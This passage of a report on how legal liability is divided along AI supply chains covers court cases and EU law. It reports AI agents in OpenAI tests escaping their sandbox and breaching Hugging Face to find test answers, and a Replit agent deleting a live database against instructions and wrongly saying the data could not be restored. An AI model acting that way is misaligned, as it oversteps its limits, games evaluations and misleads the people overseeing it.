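| Who can monitor its use? | The developer, within the limits of its contracts; customers can monitor their own use | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can correct it? | The developer, for every customer at once; customers can adjust it only with the tools they are given | Whoever has a copy; the developer can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer can suspend a customer or retire the model | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work |

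Some arrangements fall in between. Cobbe and colleagues note that Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models on their own cloud services. The cloud company may then be better placed than the developer to monitor the model or cut off a customer.

In the dosing case, much would depend on how A released the model. If B had fine-tuned it on A's service, A could have repeated its tests on B's version and might have found that the model now answered dosing questions and still confused units. If B had downloaded the weights, A might never have learned that B existed. Widder and Nafus interviewed an open-source developer who saw this lack of control as the whole point of open source.

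But A would still have chosen to publish a model with a known fault, and it could have put a clear warning on the download page. Widder and Nafus describe a company that released its software as open source but also offered a download to people who signed up with an email address. A developer with a list of such addresses could warn those people about a fault, but it couldn't make them fix it, and it couldn't reach anyone who had taken the open-source copy.

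One advantage of downloaded weights is that investigators can test the exact model that produced the wrong dose after an accident, as long as someone has kept a copy. A developer that runs its own service can correct a fault quickly for everyone, but it may replace the model before anyone has examined it.

A developer that can monitor its customers may still choose not to. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended to do. Anthropic now requires business customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and use of its models, and it can suspend those that break its rules. This lets it learn about its direct customers, but it would have to ask them about their own customers.

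The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers should consider how a system is released when they decide who should address its risks. This makes sense for monitoring and withdrawal, which depend heavily on who runs the model. The release method matters less for pre-release tests, which the developer can do either way.

### Control over the use and control over the model

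Providers have a reasonable argument for making customers responsible for outputs. The customer chooses the task, knows who will act on the answer and can add checks that suit the setting. A provider with thousands of customers couldn't study each product without making access much slower and more expensive. If it had to pay for every injury, it would probably raise prices for everyone, so a company that used the model to write advertisements would help pay for the risks of one that used it to calculate doses.

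The usual reply is that customers can't test or repair the model. They typically can't inspect its training or see all of the provider's test results, and both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid them from reverse-engineering it. The provider can also change the model after a customer has tested it. OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but a change in how often the model confuses pounds with kilograms might not qualify as a material reduction.

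Customers can do some testing, although the reply says they can't. C could have asked B's model 200 questions that gave weights in pounds and compared the answers with a prescribing table. If the model got one such question in 50 wrong, C would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one error. If it got only one in 10,000 wrong, that chance would have been 2%. Customers can therefore look for common faults in their own area, but a provider that receives reports from many customers has a much better chance of finding rare ones.

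C could also have protected the patient without repairing the model, by blocking any dose that disagreed with the table. Many other uses of AI have no such table. If C had sold software that summarised patients' histories, it could not have checked every summary automatically and would have depended much more on A and B to find and fix the model's faults.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the organisation using an AI system should keep primary responsibility, and that others should share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the dosing case, D would be mainly responsible for how its staff used the application, while A, B and C would each answer for their own failings.

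## Court cases and incidents: who is sued and who is held liable

Companies can divide a loss among themselves by contract, but an injured person who never signed those contracts can choose whom to sue. Lawsuits over AI show whom people sue and whom the defendants blame.

How much a case establishes depends on how far it has gone. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss a claim, an American judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claim can go ahead. A verdict decides who is liable, though a higher court can overturn it. A settlement ends the case without any finding, often on secret terms.

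### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a deployer and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and another page on the same website gave the correct policy. Air Canada refused a refund, so Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

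Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It added that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member rejected both arguments. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's arithmetic cost Moffatt $20.)

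*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Air Canada as calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal used those words to describe what Air Canada's argument amounted to. Air Canada never explained why it thought it wasn't liable.

The tribunal did not need to know who had made the chatbot, and Air Canada didn't tell it. If an outside supplier was involved, Air Canada would have had to pursue it separately. The decision supports holding a deployer liable to its customers, but it doesn't help to divide a loss between the deployer and companies further up the supply chain. It is also a weak precedent, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it failed to produce.

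### Mobley v. Workday: a software supplier and its customers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

Workday runs the platform, but some screening features came from HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024. Each employer chooses which features to switch on. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) points out that Mobley could have sued the employers, but his complaint named only Workday.

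In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes did not cover it because they apply to employers and their agents, and it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley, the plaintiff, to argue that Workday was an agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims that the software had put protected groups at a disadvantage.

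Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over one of their traditional functions, deciding which applicants to reject. If Mobley's account was right, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggested that no person had read his application.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about an imaginary vendor that secretly designs its software to reject every graduate of a historically Black college. Its unknowing customers wouldn't have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that treating vendors as agents closes this gap and stops companies from escaping liability by handing their hiring decisions to someone else.

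An agent normally works under someone's control, but employers can't inspect how Workday scores applicants. Chang answers that employers still have a right of control because they can switch off a feature, overrule a result or end the contract. On this view, a vendor that scores candidates is an agent, but one that only stores their applications is not. The agency theory may not cover the developer of a model that the vendor uses, since the employer hasn't obviously delegated anything to that developer.

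Later rulings mostly went against Workday. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she held that Workday's liability under California law did not depend on whether its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The following month, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

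In May 2026, however, Workday won an important dispute about evidence. A magistrate judge decided that it did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and lawyer–client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Privilege can therefore limit what a court orders a company to disclose. In the dosing case, the patient might have had trouble getting the results of A's tests for unit errors if A's lawyers had organised them.

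Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of age claimants and refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions. In its filings, Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

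That last comparison is weak evidence that the software made no difference. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so both groups would report those outcomes even if the software rejected older people more often. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the data the applicants obtained don't include ages.

The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

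### Garcia v. Character Technologies: an application maker and an alleged supplier

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. That October, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The founders had developed language models at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 under a deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology.

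Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to a dangerous product. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character Technologies had argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept that at that stage. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in building the component into the app.

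In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the companies also settled with families in other states. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Google paid anything, or how much. Of these cases, this one came closest to testing whether a company in A's position is liable for an application that another company built, but it ended before a jury could decide.

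### Benavides v. Tesla: a manufacturer and a driver

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

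Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, caused the crash, not a design defect, as CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. It also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee accepted some of the blame but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

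In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million.

| | Tesla | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 33% | 67% |
| Share of the victims' losses | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None |
| Outcome | Owes about $243 million if its appeal fails | Settled before the trial on private terms |

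Tesla's share of the losses was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's $86 million share. Few drivers could pay that much, and the victims will probably never receive most of it. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected it from Tesla.

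Less than a fifth of the damages awarded against Tesla depended on the division of fault. Most were punitive damages, which courts award to punish bad conduct rather than to compensate for a share of the harm. A party with a third of the fault can therefore pay much more than the party with two thirds.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

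That limit would be about $128 million if the court triples only Tesla's share of the victims' loss, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million. If the court triples the whole loss, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change. The jury's percentages could therefore also affect the punitive damages, even though punitive damages serve a different purpose.

Business groups also support Tesla, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

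### Google's search summaries

Google trains the model behind the AI summaries in its search results, builds it into the search engine and shows the summaries to the public, so it is the developer, integrator and deployer. In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the summaries.

According to Schneier, Google argued unsuccessfully that users can check the answers themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Schneier agrees, and compares Google to a newspaper, which is liable for what it chooses to print, rather than to a phone company, which only carries other people's words. Ordinary search results mostly direct readers to other people's pages, whereas the AI rewrites those pages.

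That comparison is convincing about who is responsible for the wording, but it doesn't settle how careful Google has to be. A newspaper publishes far fewer statements than Google, and an editor can read each one first. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. He assumes that each of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, but Google still could not have people check every summary.

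Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the product if it holds. He welcomes the pressure on Google to make harmful errors much rarer, for the sake of both users and the people the summaries describe. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. MacIsaac may not have used the product, so Google could hardly argue that he should have checked the answer. His case was still under way in June 2026.

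### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

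On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

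In the complaint, Bonta rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He is in effect answering the excuse that Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat." OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

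OpenAI acknowledges that its models escaped and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said the company's response includes publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but Attorney General Bonta alleges that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

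Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants would give 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each of a million misled users instead would give $5 billion.

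The suit is at its earliest stage, and its claims are still allegations except for what OpenAI has admitted. Because it is a public enforcement action, it would not settle what OpenAI owes Hugging Face or the owners of the five datasets. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. Those suits concern a released product, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from models that no customer had used.

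### Whether one company is easier to hold liable

The table lists the roles that each defendant held and the main argument it made against liability.

| Case | Defendant's roles | Its main argument | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Deployer; who made the chatbot is unknown | Not liable for the chatbot; the customer could have checked | Final decision against Air Canada |
| Mobley | Integrator | Employers made the decisions | Preliminary rulings; hearing in March 2027 |
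| Garcia | Character Technologies: developer, integrator and deployer; Google: alleged supplier | Character Technologies: output is speech; Google: the companies were separate | Settled |
| Benavides | Developer and manufacturer | The driver caused the crash | Verdict against Tesla; under appeal |
| Google's summaries | Developer, integrator and deployer | Users can check and know not to trust AI blindly | Ruling against Google |
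| California's suit | Developer, and user of its own models in tests | Every major lab has the same problem | Allegations |

When one company fills several roles, a claimant has fewer points to argue. Google could not blame a separate model maker for a bad summary, and OpenAI could not blame a careless customer for the attack on Hugging Face. Workday, by contrast, has spent years disputing whether a supplier is the right defendant. If one company had done the work of A, B and C in the dosing case, the patient would not have to show whether the unit error came from the original model or from the fine-tuning. The company would also find it harder to plead ignorance, because its own testers would have found the fault.

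But the other disputes remain even when fewer companies are involved. Tesla made both the car and the software, yet more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the driver took most of the blame. OpenAI can dispute whether its precautions were unreasonable or its public statements misleading, even though everyone agrees that the models were its own.

Six cases are also too few for a fair comparison. They come from three countries, and the losses range from an air fare to two deaths. The decision on Moffatt's claim came about 15 months after the chatbot's answer, but small claims are meant to be quick.

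The attack on Hugging Face would have raised harder questions about liability if a bank had been running the agents, because Bonta could have accused OpenAI of making them dangerous, the bank of failing to supervise them, or both. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect substantial penalties for companies whose agents do damage, then more lawsuits as those companies fight back. The technology chief of a large hedge fund told them that if someone breached the firm's systems, he would call its general counsel first.

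### Two incidents that never reached a judgment

Some disputes involving several companies end in public statements instead of lawsuits. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear sold by FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics with them. FoloToy had built the bear on an OpenAI model.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. FoloToy thanked the researchers for pointing out the risks, stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales later that month with what it described as stronger safeguards. Testers had found the problem before anyone reported an injury to a child, so there was nobody to compensate.

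OpenAI could suspend FoloToy at once because FoloToy needed access to its service, but it did so only after outsiders had tested the toy. The power to cut off a customer is of little use if the supplier doesn't find out what the customer is selling. The suspension also put the blame on FoloToy, although the toy's words came from a model that OpenAI had trained.

In the other incident, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

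Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit then began automatically separating the database that customers use for development from the live one. Masad did not blame Anthropic, which was sensible whatever the model's faults, because Replit had decided what the agent could access. A model that ignores an instruction does much less damage if it can't access live data.

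| | FoloToy's bear | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | OpenAI, which suspended FoloToy | Anthropic, which Replit did not blame |
| Who apologised? | FoloToy thanked the researchers | Replit's chief executive |
| Who paid? | Nobody had an injury to claim for; FoloToy lost some sales | Replit promised a refund |
| Who changed the product? | FoloToy | Replit |

In both incidents, the company whose name was on the product made the changes. This matches voters' tendency to blame whoever seems to be in charge, though that company was also best placed to make the changes. Both incidents were cheap to resolve. If Lemkin had lost the data permanently and his business had failed, Replit might have been less willing to accept the blame alone.

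### Why reported cases are a biased sample

People who sue look for defendants who can pay. The patient in the dosing case would have little reason to sue B, which has only $50,000, however much B deserved it. Court records will therefore tend to show large companies as the culprits and leave out small ones that were equally careless.

Convenience also affects who is sued. Mobley could have sued dozens of employers, each over one rejection. Suing their common supplier let him challenge the rejections together and let thousands of other applicants join him. A supplier that serves a whole industry is therefore an attractive defendant, even if its customers were more at fault.

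A company's own records can also lead to claims against it. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI companies have publicly predicted many of the harms that people might sue over, which helps to prove that those harms were foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. If that happens, companies that tested and warned will face more cases than companies that avoided finding out. VandeHei and Allen also say that frequent warnings could instead help the companies by showing that they took the dangers seriously.

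Settlements remove a different set of cases. Two sides that expect the same result can save legal fees by settling, so the disputes that reach trial are disproportionately those in which the sides expect different results. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the verdict in Benavides, according to Electrek (2026). Ignoring legal costs, if Tesla had expected to pay $243 million after losing, refusing would have saved it money on average only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. It probably expected a smaller award, and it also had dozens of similar cases in which a reputation for settling could be expensive.

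Settlements are usually private, so the public usually can't see how companies divide the cost. No division of fault between a developer, an integrator and a deployer has been published in any of the six cases. The only percentages come from Benavides, and they divide fault between a manufacturer and a driver.

Many harms never become disputes. Few people would go to a tribunal over $650, and nobody knows how many other travellers believed the same chatbot and gave up. A job applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether software rejected the application, a recruiter did, or nobody read it. If the patient in the dosing case had already been seriously ill, the doctors might have blamed the injury on the illness without anyone checking the dose.

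## Laws in force: how they divide duties and losses

Liability law can compensate victims after an injury, but many victims of AI harms never sue. Lawmakers have therefore also given companies duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. A regulator enforces these duties and can fine a company that breaks them, even if the breach injured nobody.

The patient in the dosing case would receive nothing from a fine. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, fines that the AI Office imposes over AI systems go into the EU's budget. But the two kinds of law are connected, because a victim may find it easier to sue a company that has broken a safety duty.

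On 5 December 2026, several of the most important laws had passed but did not yet apply.

| Law | Who enforces it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties of companies that make general-purpose models | European Commission | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Mostly national regulators | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
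| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Injured people, in national courts | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | The attorney general; victims of discrimination can sue under older laws | Covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | Courts, in any suit over harm from AI | Applies since January 2026 |
| India's Consumer Protection Act | Consumers, in special commissions | Applies since 2020 |

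### Roles under the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. A "provider" under the Act develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. A model is part of a system, the finished product that people use.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. C's dosing application would probably be a medical device that needs such an assessment.

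| Party | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| B, fine-tuner | Supplier of a component | Agree in writing what information and help it will give C |
| C, integrator | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it |
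| D, deployer | Deployer | Follow C's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |

A must give companies that plan to use its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. A's passage on unit errors might satisfy this duty, but the Commission could argue that one passage in a long document is not enough for a good understanding of the model. Developers that release a model free under an open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

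Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties to disclose information do not adequately address fragmented responsibility for AI agents. The dosing case suggests the same is true of simpler products, since even good documentation of A's model could not have described how B's training changed it.

### How a company becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act stops companies from avoiding a provider's duties by changing a product that someone else made. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

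- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

C is a provider even without Article 25, because it built the application and sells it. But if D had bought a general office chatbot and set it up to calculate doses, D would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have all the duties that C has in the original case, which few clinics would expect.

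The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to share information with the new provider and give it reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This exception is sensible for a company that never wanted medical customers, but it also allows the original provider to avoid the duty to help by including a sentence in its terms of use, although the new provider may have nobody else to ask.

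### The one-third test for fine-tuners

Article 25 covers systems, not models, so it doesn't settle when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, that happens when the fine-tuner's training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Its duties then cover only what it changed.

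If A used 10²⁵ operations to train its model, the line is

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which a model learns. If A's model has 100 billion parameters and B trains it on 100 million tokens, B uses about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 1/55,000 of the computing that would make B a model provider. To reach the threshold, B would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. Training by trial and error can use much more computing because the model has to generate many answers, but a start-up would still rarely come close to the threshold.

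If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing the original developer used, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. B would also be far below the lower threshold.

The test is practical because companies can estimate their computing before they start, and thousands of small businesses that make minor changes to a general-purpose model don't have to document it. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. B removed the refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing A used, and that change contributed to an injury. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of technical measures in general. They argue that regulators like these measures because they are easy to define, but that they are often poor indicators of the harm a model might do in a particular use. Wang and colleagues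 recommend regulating uses and effects instead.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do regulate uses, but they mostly bind C and D. If B sells only a model, it is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and its main duty is the written agreement with C. That would change if B sold a finished medical product under its own name.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Article 25 is among the delayed provisions, so no company will become a provider under it before those dates.

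If C starts selling its application before August 2028 and never significantly changes the design, C can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. C might not benefit for long, because AI products change often and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

The Commission also has until August 2027 to identify duties it can limit because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. These can include duties under Article 25, so the division of duties described above could still change for medical devices before it applies.

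Other amendments tightened the rules. Regulators will be able to fine an original provider that refuses to help the company that has taken over its role, and a supplier or provider that fails to make the required written agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small supplier with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000, while a large one with €10 billion would risk up to €300 million.

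The amendments also affect which regulator is in charge. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, so such a product can have a single main regulator. In the dosing case, which involves several companies, the Commission would supervise A's model and national authorities would supervise C and D, so each regulator may see only part of the chain.

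### Who is liable for a defective product in the EU

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) is the final text of the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still covers older products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A directive works through national laws, so the patient would sue under a member state's law.

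Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software counts as a product whether customers download it or use it online, and the makers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including the mistakes they make when they aren't concentrating. A nurse who enters pounds instead of kilograms is making a very predictable mistake. A's passage on unit errors would do little to protect A, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

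The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defects in components that it built in or agreed to include. C would therefore be liable even if the fault was entirely in B's model. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective, so the patient could sue B and perhaps A. D only used the product, so its liability would depend on other national law.

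Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment.
2. It changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

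B's removal of the refusals could easily meet both. The directive is concerned with danger, so it doesn't matter that B used very little computing. B could be liable as a manufacturer even if its modification was too small to make it a model provider under the AI Act.

### The companies' defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. A could argue that its model was safe for medicine as long as the model refused to give doses. But this defence fails if the defect came from software or a substantial modification within A's control, which includes changes that A authorised.

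How A released the model could therefore decide the case. If A let B remove the refusals through A's own fine-tuning service, a court might well find that A had consented. If B downloaded the model and changed it alone, A would have a better argument that it had not consented, although a licence that expressly allows changes could weaken that argument. Under the directive's preamble, merely making it technically possible to connect a component is not consent, and A might ask a court to apply the same reasoning to modifications.

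Component makers have a further defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. A and B could both cite C's missing check. A modifier can escape liability if it proves that the defect concerns a part it did not affect, so B could argue that the unit errors came from A. This is hard to prove for a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout the model. B has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty favours the patient.

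Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence wouldn't help A, because its own testers had found the unit errors. C also couldn't rely on never having heard of them, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

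The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software. If A's model had been a volunteer project, C could not have shared the loss with its developer.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who can show that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. This could include A's test results, B's training records and C's logs. The court may also require a defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them clearly. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

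When courts order disclosure, they have to protect trade secrets and confidential communications with lawyers, so an argument like Workday's over its bias tests could arise in Europe too. The directive also leaves the disclosure of evidence held by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law, so the patient may need to sue A as well as C to be sure of getting A's tests.

There are several other ways to establish a defect or its effects:

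| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

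The last presumption was written with technologies such as machine learning in mind. The patient would not need to explain how B's model worked or why that made the case difficult. The defendant can challenge every presumption with its own evidence, so the patient's burden of proof is lighter but does not shift entirely to the companies.

The first presumption connects liability to the AI Act. For instance, if the dosing application lacked the logs the Act requires, a court would presume that it was defective. Because of the delay, however, C will not have this duty until August 2028. Before then, the patient would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, or on a different presumption.

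### Several companies and one victim

Liability under the directive is joint and several, and a company that pays the patient can seek contribution from the others under national law. If A, B and C were all liable and A paid the full $1,000,000, it could recover at most $50,000 from B and $300,000 from C. A would bear the remaining $650,000, unless it could recover some of that from D under national law.

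Under the directive, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce compensation. The nurse's failure to check the dose would therefore not reduce what the manufacturers owe the patient. In Benavides, by contrast, Florida's rule limited Tesla's share of the compensation because the driver was mostly at fault.

Contracts can't limit what the companies owe the patient, but if B is a small enterprise, its customer C can agree in advance not to recover from B any of what C pays the patient. The EU allowed this to encourage small software companies. Such an agreement gives B less reason to be careful, but B had little to lose anyway, and the patient can still sue B directly.

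The directive covers only certain losses to people: death, injury (including psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and destruction of personal data. It would not have covered Jason Lemkin's business database or the discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges. People with such claims have to use other laws.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help with some of those other claims. It would have applied when national law required the claimant to prove fault, for example in a claim against a deployer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

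The proposal would have made two main changes. A person who suspected that a high-risk system had caused harm could have asked a court to order its provider or deployer to disclose evidence, even before suing. If the claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, the court could also, in some circumstances, have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did.

Companies and people with purely financial losses could have benefited, as could victims of discrimination. They now depend on national rules of evidence, which vary. The withdrawal matters less for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive offers similar help and doesn't require proof of fault.

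The proposal might not have helped the patient in the dosing case much against D anyway. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person caused the damage by acting on it, and in this case a nurse gave the dose. The proposal also left claimants to prove fault themselves and had no rule for dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer.

### Colorado's rule on relative fault

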